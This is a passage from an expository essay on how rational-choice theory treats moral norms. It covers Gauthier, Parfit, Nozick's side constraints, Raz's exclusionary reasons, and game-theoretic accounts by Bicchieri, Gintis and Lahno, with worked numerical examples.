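and dividing both sides by *qr*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*₁)/(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*u*₁/[*r*(*u*₂ − *u*₁)].

The ratio on the left measures how much more likely people are to find honest partners than to fall for cheats. On the right, the first term compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects the danger of meeting a cheat, and it shrinks as constrained maximisers become more common.

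With *u*₁ = 1/3, *u*₂ = 2/3 and *r* = 1/2, the two terms are 2 and 1, so *p*/*q* must exceed 3. Suppose constrained maximisers recognise each other 60% of the time. If straightforward maximisers exploit them in 15% of their meetings, *p*/*q* is 4, and constrained maximisers average about 0.41 while straightforward maximisers average 0.38. If the exploitation rate doubles to 30%, *p*/*q* drops to 2, and straightforward maximisers average more, at 0.43 against 0.38.

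With the same payoffs, the threshold is 1 + 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of people who are constrained. It falls from 11 when one person in ten is constrained to about 2.1 when nine in ten are. A lone honest person among cheats has nobody to cooperate with, so she cannot gain from constraint. This kind of honesty can benefit people once it is common enough, but the condition does not explain how it becomes common.

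The result depends on translucency. If nobody could tell the two kinds of people apart, a constrained maximiser willing to cooperate would fall for cheats at least as often as she found partners. The ratio could then not exceed 1, which is always below the threshold. If cheats could never hide, *q* would be zero and constraint would be advantageous wherever honest people sometimes recognised each other. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, points out that it would be better still to seem trustworthy and cheat whenever cheating brings a gain. Gauthier replied that people are not good enough at deception, but he later gave up the claim that they could not deceive others.

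Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation and then argues that it applies to fewer cases than Gauthier thought, working only for a single person who joins a population that follows fixed rules and does not choose rationally. This is because the condition treats *r* as given. If everyone is choosing what kind of person to be, *r* depends on those choices, and someone who expects the others to choose cheating has no reason to choose constraint.

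Uzan-Milofsky objects to an earlier step in Gauthier's theory. Gauthier assumes that fully rational people want to leave a world without cooperation and will therefore pursue mutual advantage instead of individual benefit. She argues that this assumption already contains the impartiality he hoped to derive, so he presupposes morality. In 1993 Gauthier stopped defending the book, though he still defended the project. He came to think that he should have started with an assurance game instead of the prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each person would rather cooperate as long as the other does, so the obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust rather than the temptation to cheat.

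### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Even if constraint benefits the agent, Gauthier must also show that it is rational to act on a disposition to constrain oneself. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational for a person to acquire the disposition because it brings her the most utility she can practically get from dealing with others, and once she has it, it is rational for her to act morally towards people who share it. Parfit accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but denies that this makes it rational to act on it.

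He imagines a man and a woman on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. The man regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to make the woman his slave. She can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and she does so. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, she should refuse, even though she will die.

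Gauthier once accepted that conclusion. He later said that a person need not act on a disposition after learning that acquiring it had made her life go worse. Parfit therefore changes the story so that ignoring threats has already saved the woman's life once, which means that acquiring the disposition was good for her on the whole. A rescue party has just landed, and she will soon be free if she hands over the coconut. Gauthier's revised view still implies that refusing would be rational.

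He could avoid this by saying that acting on a disposition is rational only while the disposition is useful to have. But then he could no longer show that it is always rational to keep an agreement. Being trustworthy helps a person when others are deciding whether to deal with her. But if she can later break her promise quickly and in secret, and is not negotiating with anyone else, she would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

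In another of Parfit's cases, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such acts are rational because they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and needs no convincing. Burning the manuscripts now does only harm, but on Gauthier's view it is still rational because it results from a useful state of mind.

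Gauthier had two further defences. The first was that people are better off if they accept his view of rationality. Parfit answers that a belief can be useful and still be false, as it would be if a demon rewarded people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. The second, which Gauthier gave in a discussion of nuclear deterrence, was that nobody can consistently adopt a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit replies that a policy of being trustworthy succeeds because of what others can see in a person when they make agreements with her. If she later keeps a promise in secret, that is an unwelcome side effect, and the policy would have worked just as well without it.

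Parfit seems right about this, but his argument weakens a justification of moral conduct more than an explanation of it. He and Gauthier agree that people should acquire the disposition if it is useful, and that someone who has it will often keep promises to her own disadvantage. They disagree only about whether she is then acting rationally, and a social scientist can predict what she does without settling that question.

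Treating a moral norm as a means to other ends can explain why someone adopted it without explaining a particular act. Suppose an employee became honest because honest people get better jobs, and today she could pad a claim without anyone finding out. Her career goals explain why she became honest, but not why she is honest today, because today's honesty does nothing for her career. Either she now wants to be honest for its own sake, or she no longer treats cheating as an option. The social scientist therefore needs another account to explain how the norm affects her choice.

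### Elster: norms do not aim at outcomes

Elster's objection applies to every attempt to treat norm-following as a means to an end. *Rationality and social norms* (1991) contrasts economic man, who is "pulled" by the prospect of future rewards and looks out for improvements, with sociological man, who is "pushed" to do what the norm prescribes even if apparently better options turn up. Opp quotes an earlier version of the argument, in which Elster says that rationality tells a person what to do if she wants a certain result, whereas the simplest norms just say "Do X, or: Don't do X". Some norms do have conditions, such as a duty to return a favour, but these refer to what has already happened and not to what the action will achieve. If Elster is right, a theorist who asks what the agent hoped to gain has misunderstood the action.

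Opp mentions a fitting scene from Tchaikovsky's opera *Eugene Onegin*. Two friends meet for a duel and sing together, asking whether they should laugh and part as friends before there is blood on their hands. They answer no, though both can see that this would be better.

In Opp's view, none of Elster's contrasts holds. He counts a good conscience as an outcome of obeying a norm, and his wide version of the theory allows for people who follow norms without calculating. He adds that norms concern the future, since a rule about tipping applies to future meals. Sometimes norms even require attention to outcomes, as a rule against lying may make an exception where the truth would do serious harm.

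The remark about tipping misses Elster's point, because a rule can cover future occasions without requiring anyone to aim at a future result. The appeal to conscience is stronger, but it faces the same difficulty as Coleman's inner punishments. Opp would have to show that the feeling motivates people to obey.

Opp has a stronger argument, which starts from Elster's concession that a person may compromise when a norm demands one thing and self-interest another. Opp asks whether the compromise isn't simply what she thinks best overall. It need not be, since a boat pushed one way by the wind and another by the current also ends up somewhere in between without choosing its course. But if people shift their compromises in an orderly way as the costs change, a preference ranking can describe what they do, and Elster's contrast becomes much less sharp.

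Opp argues that heavy, visible losses in duels and vendettas do not prove that the participants gained nothing, and that only a detailed study of the case could settle the question. A man who refuses to fight may lose his standing, and a family known for taking revenge may suffer fewer attacks. If such benefits explain why people fight, the norm is a means and Elster is wrong about these cases. If the only benefit is a clear conscience, Opp can still fit the duel into his wide theory, but he then treats honour as one of the duellist's ends rather than as a means to another.

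## Moral norms as limits on what may be chosen

If an employee treats honesty as a constraint, she rules out padding her expense claim and does not weigh what she would gain by it. The norm works more like a budget than a preference. A shopper with 50 euros does not weigh an 80-euro coat against the other things she wants, because she cannot buy it. But the employee can pad the claim, so theorists who treat norms as constraints have to explain how a norm can remove an option that she is able to choose.

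### Goals and side constraints

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of the idea that moral norms limit what people may choose in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that people have rights that limit what others may do to them, however much good violating those rights would bring about.

Nozick thought of rights as side constraints, which restrict how a person may pursue any goal, including the goal of preventing rights violations. Suppose a mob is about to kill five innocent people in revenge for a crime, and the sheriff can calm it only by hanging a sixth innocent person as the culprit. If his goal is to minimize rights violations, he should hang the sixth, since one violation is fewer than five. On Nozick's view, he may try to save the five in other ways, but he may not kill an innocent person to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert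 Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the view with a case in which one killing would prevent three others.

A sheriff who merely dislikes killing people himself might also refuse. If he counts a killing of his own as ten times as bad as one by the mob, he will refuse to hang one person to save five but will do it to save eleven. A sheriff under a side constraint will refuse in both cases.

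The two attitudes also differ when all the violations would be the agent's own. Suppose the employee expects that money troubles will lead her to pad five claims next year, and that padding one today would get her moved to a post without expenses. If she considers each false claim as bad as losing 110 euros, padding today's claim would prevent 550 euros' worth of wrongdoing later and add 110 euros' worth now, so on moral grounds alone she should pad it. A side constraint forbids this because it applies to what she is doing now and does not require her to keep down her lifetime total of false claims.

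### The paradox of deontology

Philosophers call norms deontological if they concern the action itself, regardless of its consequences, and many have found such norms paradoxical. If killing is wrong because it is bad when people are killed, then five killings are worse than one, and a sheriff who refuses to kill one person to prevent five killings seems to defeat the purpose of the rule he is following.

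The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the paradox to the assumptions that a kind of action is wrong because of its typical results and that the badness of results adds up across victims. The first assumption belongs to a wider programme of explaining every other normative notion in terms of goodness. In *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, Nair traces this programme back at least to G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903).

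Nozick rejected sacrificing one person to benefit others. A person may sensibly accept some pain now to avoid worse pain later, because she is the one who benefits. But when a sheriff hangs one man to save five others, the hanged man gets nothing in return. Nozick said that there is no "social entity" that makes the sacrifice for its own good, only different people with their own lives.

According to the encyclopedia, Nozick's argument does not defeat utilitarianism so easily. A utilitarian can hold, without believing in a social entity, that it is rational to reduce suffering wherever it occurs, and that enduring pain for one's own later benefit is just the one-person case. Nozick also needs the claim that others wrong a person by imposing a sacrifice on him, and this does not follow even if nobody has to sacrifice himself for others.

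Nozick tried to support side constraints by pointing to the human capacity to live by a plan of one's own, which gives a life its meaning. According to Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick* (2022), side constraints protect this capacity. But Nozick noticed that the paradox then returns, because one could ask why people should not simply maximise the total amount of meaning in the world. The philosopher Ralf Bader answers on Nozick's behalf that others have to respect a person's choices because she is the kind of being whose life can have meaning, and that rights are not a means of producing meaningful lives.

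Bader's answer is consistent, though it will not persuade anyone who thinks only results matter. Respecting a person is different from increasing the number of people whom others respect, and the sheriff can always respect the sixth man by leaving him alone. Lecture notes from Pomona College add that the sheriff does not face conflicting requirements, because he must not kill but has no duty to save the five, although he may save them if he can do so without violating a side constraint. So the paradox shows that nobody can derive side constraints from the goal of minimising violations, but it does not show that a person who observes them is confused.

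### Reasons that do not count

According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, a norm can also limit choice by ruling out some of the reasons for taking an option while leaving the option itself available. He said such a norm provides an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act for certain other reasons.

Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, explains the idea with the example of a woman who has promised to meet a friend for lunch. She then feels tired, and a neighbour invites her to brunch. These are real reasons to skip the lunch, but because she promised, she should not break the appointment for them. She may break it if an elderly relative urgently needs help, because the promise does not exclude reasons of that kind. Raz called an obligation like this a protected reason. It combines an ordinary reason to keep the appointment with an exclusionary reason not to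 break it for some of the competing reasons.

Heuer objects to treating a promise as just a very strong reason, because many promises are trivial, while some reasons that involve no obligation are weighty. Strength alone cannot explain why a promise may defeat a very attractive alternative yet yield to an emergency. Suppose someone's promise to go to a lunch has a weight of 3, a competing brunch 4 and a relative's emergency 10. If the promise excludes the brunch but not the emergency, she goes to the lunch rather than the brunch, but breaks the promise for the emergency. She still goes to the lunch if the brunch's weight rises to 40. A promise that beat this brunch by weight alone would have to weigh more than 40, so it would also beat the emergency.

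The excluded reasons keep some of their force. In Raz's example, a father promises to choose his son's school purely in the boy's interests. The best school turns out to be distant and expensive. He should send his son there, but he still has reason to avoid the fees and the long journey, so some conflict remains. He would have been lucky if the best school had been cheap and nearby. Raz therefore distinguishes between what a person ought to do on the balance of all her ordinary reasons and which of those reasons she ought to act on.

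Heuer adds that the exclusion works in only one direction. Someone who keeps her lunch appointment because she enjoys her friend's company does nothing wrong. She would act wrongly only if she broke it for an excluded reason.

Critics doubt that a norm can govern motives in this way. Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, points out that a person who promises to collect a friend from the airport promises to be there, not to have particular motives. He also argues that people cannot choose which reason they act for, so the father who chooses a school cannot decide to be moved by his son's interests.

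Adams nevertheless keeps the concept and changes what it applies to. On his account, an excluded reason no longer counts towards the decision. He compares it to evidence that American police have obtained illegally, which the jury has to ignore even if it is reliable. Similarly, a vegetarian may agree that a hamburger is tasty, but making it tastier would not give her more reason to eat it. Adding something rotten to the burger, by contrast, would remove that reason for everyone, because the burger would no longer be tasty.

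This version suits an explanation of choice better than Raz's does, because a theorist can leave the disqualified reasons out of the calculation without assuming that people control their motives. But it gives up some of what Raz wanted, because if the school fees no longer count, it is harder to explain why the father still regrets them.

Emran Mian raises a more general doubt in *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons*. He argues that examples of complete exclusion are extremely hard to find, and that anything weaker looks just like weight. The lunch example answers part of this. The promise excludes the brunch completely but does not exclude the emergency at all, and no single weight for the promise gives that result. A critic could set the weight of the brunch to zero whenever there is a promise, but that would still be exclusion. Mian could still reasonably doubt that many people ignore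 such temptations completely.

### Kuran: when no permissible option is left

Economists have tried to build limits of this kind into the standard model of choice. Kuran (1998), in *Moral overload and its alleviation*, begins with a traveller whose bill at a roadside restaurant is 13.64 dollars. The traveller thinks the waitress deserves the usual 15% tip, about 2.05 dollars, but he has only notes of 5, 10 and 50 dollars and is too tired to wait for change. He leaves 15 dollars, a tip of 1.36. He will probably never see her again, but he drives off feeling slightly guilty.

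Tippit sets out the model behind the story. A person's feasible set contains everything her money, time and circumstances allow. Her values rule out some of these options, and the rest form her moral opportunity set. Suppose a woman has 10 free hours a week and believes she owes at least 6 to her sick father and at least 3 to a charity. Her feasible set contains every way of dividing up the 10 hours. Her moral opportunity set contains only the divisions that meet both minimums, which leave her at most one hour for herself.

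If her job then takes 2 of her free hours, she has 8 left for duties that need 9. Her moral opportunity set is now empty, a condition Kuran calls moral overload. It can also arise when a person's values become more demanding. Even with all 10 hours free, she would be overloaded if she came to believe that her father needed 8 of them.

A model that simply deleted forbidden options would fail here, because it would leave her nothing to choose, and she has to spend the week somehow. Kuran avoids this by letting people break their moral limits at a price:

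U(x) = I(x) + M(x, x_m)

I(x) is the satisfaction she gets from option *x* apart from morality, and x_m is the option that just meets her minimums. M is zero if she meets them and negative if she falls short, possibly more negative the further short she falls. Guilt therefore counts against an option but does not settle the choice. Even with 10 free hours, she may give her father only 5, enjoy the extra time and feel guilty about it. The traveller's case is similar, since he could have waited for his change.

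Kuran's model predicts nearly the same choices as the utility functions with a moral cost, and he refuses to divide norms sharply into preferences and constraints. His model differs mainly in what it implies about guilt. The traveller could have avoided his guilt, but the overloaded woman feels guilty even if she makes the best choice open to her. Two people with the same values may therefore feel very different amounts of guilt because one has less time or money.

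### Heath: a limit that turns into a weight

The philosopher Joseph Heath gives norms a stricter role. Like Vanberg, he stresses that norms concern actions, not outcomes, and he concludes that a theory of choice containing only beliefs and desires has no room for them. In *Following the Rules*, he therefore modifies rational-choice theory by adding principles, which apply directly to actions.

As Tippit describes the model, the agent prunes a decision tree in three steps. She removes the options she believes are impossible, then those her norms forbid, and finally picks the remaining option with the most desirable outcome.

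Heath also gives a formula, which adds a score for the act's normative appropriateness, n(a), to its expected utility:

v(a) = n(a) + Σ p(o|a)u(o)

Here u(o) is the utility of an outcome, and p(o|a) is its probability if the agent performs the act. In Heath's example, there are three acts and three possible states of the world, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The first act has a norm score of 10 and the second a score of 6. The third is forbidden and scores 0. Depending on the state, the first act yields a utility of 10, 4 or 0, the second 0, 10 or 4, and the third 4, 0 or 10. The totals are:

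First act: 10 + (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 0) = 10 + 3.2 = 13.2

Second act: 6 + (0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) = 6 + 5 = 11

Third act: 0 + (0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) = 0 + 5.8 = 5.8

The norm scores reverse the agent's ranking. Without them, the totals would be 3.2, 5 and 5.8, and she would choose the forbidden act.

But suppose the third act's payoff in the 50% state rises from 10 to 26. Its expected utility is then 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 26 = 13.8, which exceeds the first act's 13.2, so she does what her norms forbid. This happens whenever the payoff exceeds 24.8. The norm is therefore a weight in the formula, not a limit. Pruning would have removed the third act regardless of its payoff.

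The two versions can give different results even before the payoff rises. If the first two acts are both permissible, an agent who rules out the third and then follows her desires will choose the second, because 5 is more than 3.2. The formula ranks the first higher, because it still gives extra weight to the more appropriate act after the forbidden one is excluded.

Heath could reply that a payoff of 26 is not allowed, since both of his scales run from 0 to 10. A forbidden act can then total no more than 10, so it can at best tie with an act whose norm score is 10. But an act with a norm score of 6 and an expected utility of 3 totals only 9, and loses to a forbidden act that is sure to yield 10. Heath also treats the choice of scale as a matter of how important norms are relative to outcomes. If norm scores ran to 100, doing the right thing would matter ten times as much as getting the best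 outcome, but it would still be weighed against the outcome.

Tippit criticises Heath's model because it does not let people break their norms. This is true of the pruning procedure but not of the formula, where a score of zero adds nothing to an act's value but does not stop anyone from choosing it. The review of Heath's *Following the Rules* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* likewise describes his norms as able to outweigh ordinary desires. Heath later develops more complicated formulas for particular problems, so the difficulty applies to this simple version.

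*Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior* (Isaac 1995) distinguishes between strongly and weakly rule-governed actions. An action is strongly rule-governed if the rule influences it regardless of features of the situation that might justify an exception. It is weakly rule-governed if it shows a consistent preference for following the rule, where that preference can respond to every detail of the case. Heath's pruning describes an agent whose actions are strongly rule-governed, while his formula describes one whose actions are weakly rule-governed.

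### Small risks

A strict limit is hard to apply when the agent does not know whether her action will cross it. Every car journey carries some chance of killing someone. If moral norms ruled out any chance of a violation, nobody could drive, and an employee who might misread a receipt could never file a claim.

One solution is a cut-off, as in the economist Matthew Rabin's model of a rule-following agent, who refuses an act once the probability of harm passes a set level. Suppose a driver's cut-off is 1%, and each journey has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. Each journey is far below the limit, but over 100,000 journeys the chance of at least one death is about 9.5%, so she would have to refuse them if she judged them as a single plan.

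A defender of constraints can answer that the norm applies to what a person does on each occasion. The law takes a similar view of reckless endangerment and gross negligence, which Tippit mentions as rules about the probability of harm. But someone could then divide a large risk into small ones and stay within the rule each time. For some norms, a better answer is to build knowledge into the rule. An employee who may not *knowingly* make a false claim does not break the rule by misreading a receipt. The driver does not have this excuse, since she knows she is imposing a risk.

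Nozick devoted a long chapter to the problem. According to *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Reason's review of his book, he wanted a theory of how people may respond to acts that impose significant risks without themselves violating rights. In the same chapter he suggests that a person may sometimes cross the boundary of another's rights without consent if she fully compensates him, but that killing remains forbidden because nobody can compensate the dead.

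This solution weakens Nozick's theory, because if anyone may infringe a right by paying for the damage, the right has a price and no longer limits what others may choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he conceded that such a system "embodies the use of persons as means". In his later chapter on property, he returns to the stricter view that a right lets its holder decide, whatever others offer to pay.

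### Thresholds

Many people who would refuse to hang one innocent person to save five would agree to it to save a million. Nozick left open whether rights must give way to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Richard Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), accuses him of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may well count against sacrificing one person for others without ruling it out in every case.

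Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina accept thresholds openly in *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), a book mainly about public policy. In the simplest version that Tippit reports, an act that breaks a constraint is permissible only if

T = B − C − K > 0

where B is the act's benefit, C is its cost and K is the extra amount needed to override the constraint. In another version, K multiplies the cost, so that T = B − K × C. A very large K gives an almost absolute prohibition.

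The two formulas give different results when there is more than one victim. Suppose the sheriff may kill one innocent person only to save more than 100. The first formula gives that result with K = 99 and the second with K = 100. If he would have to kill ten people, the first formula requires him to save more than 109, and the second more than 1,000. Under the first, each further victim raises the threshold by only one, as if the constraint protected only the first victim, while the second protects all ten equally.

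It is hard to see where a threshold should be set, or why saving 101 people should justify an act that saving 100 does not. Zamir and Medina let the form of the threshold depend on the issue. A defender of thresholds can add that people apply many vague standards without knowing their exact boundaries, and that the sheriff's refusal to kill one person to save five does not depend on whether the threshold is 100 or 10,000.

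A harder problem is that a threshold may be a weight. Suppose the sheriff could save 105 people by killing one, or 50 without killing anyone. Taken alone, the killing passes the first test, since 105 − 1 − 99 = 5. If he then chose the permissible act with the greatest net benefit, he would kill, because 104 is more than 50. But killing saves only 55 more people than the peaceful alternative does, far fewer than the 100 that the constraint was supposed to require. It makes more sense to count only those 55 as the benefit, in which case he may not kill. The test then works like a weight, because it leads to the same choices as subtracting 99 from the value of killing and picking the option with the highest total.

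Unlike a fixed penalty of this kind, Zamir and Medina's threshold can also determine which types of benefit count towards overriding a constraint. Saving lives might count in the sheriff's case, but the crowd's enjoyment of a hanging would not, however large the crowd. An employee with a norm of this form might pad a claim to pay for her child's urgent operation, but never for a holiday, no matter how much she wanted one.

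## Moral norms as shared expectations in games

An employee filling in an expense claim can treat the audit rate as fixed, but often what a person gains from an action depends on what other people do, which in turn depends on what they expect her to do. Game theory is the branch of rational-choice theory that deals with these situations. Many game theorists hold that a norm is a shared expectation about how everyone will behave, which gives each person a reason to behave that way too.

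### One pattern out of several

A group is in equilibrium when nobody would gain by changing her own action while the others keep theirs. Many situations have more than one equilibrium. Basu and Weibull (2002), in *Punctuality*, argue that punctuality, usually regarded as part of a culture, may simply be a response to what people expect of one another.

Suppose two colleagues have a meeting that cannot start until both are there. Coming on time takes each of them 1 unit of effort, and a prompt start is worth 3 units to each. If both are punctual, each gains 2. If only one is punctual, that person loses 1 and the latecomer gains nothing. If both are late, neither gains or loses. Each does best by doing what they expect the other to do, so the same two people, with the same tastes, could settle into either habit.

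When more than one pattern of behaviour is stable, a norm settles which one people follow, because it lets each person know what to expect of the others. Lahno (2016), in the survey *Norms as Equilibria*, points out that the norm itself comes from outside rational-choice theory. The theory implies that a pattern will not last if people gain by departing from it, but it does not determine which of the stable patterns a society will have. A stable pattern can also be unfair. In one of Lahno's examples, Adam and Berta want to spend the evening together, he at a wrestling match and she at the cinema. If they both expect the man's wish to decide, they will go to the wrestling every time, and Berta cannot improve her evening by going to the cinema alone.

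On this account a norm is both a means and part of the background. The punctual colleague comes on time because she wants the meeting to start promptly. She also takes the other's punctuality as given, much like a train timetable, and he takes hers the same way. But the norm is background in a weaker sense here than it is for the employee who never thinks of padding a claim, because the punctual colleague may well consider being late and decide against it.

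People can keep to an equilibrium without any sense of duty, so *Norms in Law and Economics* calls a mere equilibrium a convention and keeps the word "norm" for regular behaviour that people feel obliged to follow.

### Basu's three kinds of norm

In *Prelude to Political Economy*, the economist Kaushik Basu (2003) distinguishes three kinds of norm. Some limit a person's options and so work as constraints. Others change her preferences and so give her a new end. The third kind selects an equilibrium, as when drivers keep to the right because everyone else does. A norm can do this without changing the drivers' preferences or limiting their options.

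Norms that select an equilibrium are the easiest for an economist to accept, because they leave the standard model of the agent unchanged. But they can work only where there are several equilibria, and many situations that call for moral conduct seem to have just one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, which Gauthier used, two players might each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium. Expecting the other player to cooperate makes defection more tempting, because a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector.

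Repetition can create a second equilibrium. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *ρ* of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Someone who always cooperates with such a partner expects 3/(1 − *ρ*) in total. Someone who defects at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*). Cooperating is at least as good if

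3 ≥ 5(1 − *ρ*) + *ρ*, which means *ρ* ≥ 1/2.

Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so a norm can determine which equilibrium the players reach. But repetition, like reputation, cannot explain honesty towards a stranger one will never meet again.

### Gintis: the norm as choreographer

The economist Herbert Gintis thinks norms do more than choose among existing equilibria. In *Social norms as choreography* (2010), he compares a norm to a choreographer who observes something about the world and tells each person what to do. If each person does best by following the instructions when the others do, the result is a correlated equilibrium.

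In Lahno's version of the traffic-light example, a driver who crosses while the other waits gets 2, a driver who waits gets 1, and both get 0 if they collide. Suppose that in each cycle the lights are green for 50 seconds in each direction and red in both directions for 10 seconds in all. A driver who sees red does not know whether the other road has green. Five times out of six it does, so driving on would bring her only 1/6 × 2 = 0.33 on average, less than the 1 she gets by waiting. Both drivers therefore wait while both lights are red, which would not be an equilibrium without the lights because either driver would gain by going.

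Gintis applies the idea to property. Two people want a piece of land worth 60, and an injury is a loss of 80. If both fight, each loses 10 on average. If only one is prepared to fight, he takes the land, and if neither is, each gets 30 on average. If they can't tell their positions apart, in equilibrium each fights with probability 3/4 and gets 7.5 on average. But if everyone expects the person who arrived first to fight and the latecomer to retreat, the latecomer does better to retreat than to lose 10 in a fight, and the first arrival does better to stand firm. Nobody gets hurt, and people who are first half the time average 30. Respect for property, which many people regard as a moral duty, can therefore last among people who only want to avoid injury.

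Shared expectations are not enough to sustain a norm when people face temptations that the norm does not take into account. Gintis imagines police officers who receive a reward for reporting crimes and are sometimes offered bribes. If the reward is 50 and a suspect offers 120, a self-interested officer lets him go. A norm of honest policing will hold only if officers are willing to give up more than 70 to follow it. Gintis calls this willingness a "normative predisposition", and describes morality as "doing the right thing even if no one is looking". He therefore relies on officers wanting to follow the norm when honesty costs them money.

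### Bicchieri: preferences that depend on expectations

In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri (2006) argues that a social norm can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a different game. People's preference for following such a norm is conditional on two beliefs: that enough others follow it, which she calls the empirical expectation, and that enough others think one should, which she calls the normative expectation.

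Some people follow a norm only if they might be punished or rewarded. Others follow it because they want to please, and others because they accept what people expect of them as legitimate. Bicchieri thinks that only the last group will reliably follow the norm when they are anonymous.

Bicchieri's conditions concern what people believe about each other, so a norm can survive without anyone approving of it. She describes women who wear a veil although they privately dislike it, because each believes that the others wear it from conviction and expect her to do the same. Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues would not call this a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require a significant share of the group to hold the corresponding attitude, and a significant share to know that others hold it.

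Bicchieri represents the preference to conform with a utility function, which for two players is

U = π − kL

where π is the player's own payoff and L is the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to either player. The parameter k measures how sensitive she is to the norm. In the prisoner's dilemma, the norm tells each player to cooperate if the other does. When only one defects, the other gets 0 instead of 3, so L is 3. If both defect, neither has broken the norm, because it applies only when the other cooperates. The player's utilities are then:

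| Her choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −3k |
| Defect | 5 − 3k | 1 |

Cooperating with a cooperator is best if 3 > 5 − 3k, that is, if k exceeds 2/3. With k = 1, for example, defecting against a cooperator yields only 2. Defecting against a defector is still best whatever the value of k. If both players have a k above 2/3, the game therefore has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the dilemma has become a coordination problem.

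The player still has to judge how likely the other is to cooperate. If that probability is *q*, cooperating is better on average when

3*q* − 3k(1 − *q*) > (5 − 3k)*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* > (1 + 3k)/(6k − 1).

With k = 1 she cooperates only if she is more than 80% sure that the other player will, and with k = 3 the threshold is about 59%. However large k becomes, she cooperates only if she thinks the other player is more likely than not to cooperate. This is partly because Bicchieri's function makes her dislike being the victim of a breach as well as committing one. If only her own breaches counted, the required probability would be 1/(3k − 1), which falls towards zero as k grows.

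Bicchieri uses the model to explain why cooperation often starts high in repeated experiments and drops once some participants defect. Those who expected others to follow the norm discover that they were wrong. The pattern fits her account but does not establish it. As she acknowledges, a selfish player may also cooperate for a while if others might cooperate in return.

Bicchieri proposes a sharper test to distinguish norm-followers from benevolent people. The experimenter finds people who cooperate when they expect others to, then tells them that the other player will have to do the opposite of whatever they choose, so they can only exploit or be exploited. A benevolent person should choose to be exploited if they would not lose too much by it, whereas someone following a norm of mutual cooperation has no reason to. With k = 1, Bicchieri's function gives the norm-follower 2 for exploiting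 and −3 for being exploited.

### Lahno: where the obligation goes

In Lahno's view, theories that treat a norm only as a way of selecting an equilibrium cannot explain why norms bind people against their material interests. They imply that people will abandon a norm if following it keeps leaving them worse off than breaking it would. He adds that, under these theories, a norm should collapse as soon as enough people notice they could gain by breaking it, whereas real norms are much more stable.

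Bicchieri's account avoids this objection because it lets the norm change what people prefer. Lahno replies that it still leaves out obligation. What Bicchieri calls "normative" expectations are beliefs about other people's opinions. An employee may know that her colleagues think she ought to be honest, but not think so herself. She may conform because she fears them, wants to please them or feels obliged, but Bicchieri's utility function represents all three motives in the same way, as a change in the employee's preferences.

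A researcher could separate fear from obligation by making the choices anonymous, but k would only record the result. Bicchieri's function shares this limit with other utility functions, which do not explain why someone likes coffee either. Lahno accepts that her theory yields useful predictions, but his objection counts against using it as a complete account of what a norm is.

### Whether a moral norm can be conditional

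Bicchieri does not claim that her definition covers moral norms. She says that moral norms demand an unconditional commitment, at least in principle, and that she would feel repugnance at killing even in Hobbes's state of nature. One can find out which kind of norm a habitually truthful man holds by asking whether he would still tell the truth if he found that people systematically lied. If he says it would be stupid to continue, his honesty was already conditional, even if he had never thought about it.

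The same game can also represent an unconditional preference. Suppose a player's moral views lower her payoff from defecting by 2.5, whatever the other player does. Defecting is then worth 2.5 against a cooperator, less than the 3 from cooperating, and −1.5 against a defector, less than the 0 from cooperating. She cooperates in both cases. Her expectations no longer affect her choice, so the norm is simply one of her ends, and shared expectations don't help explain what she does.

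Conditional behaviour is weaker evidence of a social norm than it may seem, because a moral norm can itself be conditional. Gauthier's constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people she expects to keep them. Someone could hold that rule as a matter of conscience, and in a two-person dilemma she would behave much like Bicchieri's norm-follower. The two should behave differently if they live in a town of cheats and an honest person offers them a deal. The person with the moral rule considers only whether this partner will keep the agreement, so she cooperates. For the follower of a social norm, it also matters that hardly anyone in the town keeps agreements or thinks she should.

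Other people's conduct can also destroy a moral norm, even if people never followed the norm because others did. Bicchieri cites the testimony of concentration-camp survivors and the recollections of SS officers as evidence that people can come to accept killing when everyone around them does. She describes a gradual change in which guilt gives way to complacency. By contrast, someone who preferred to follow a norm only if others did could stop as soon as she learned that they had stopped, and would have no reason to feel guilty.

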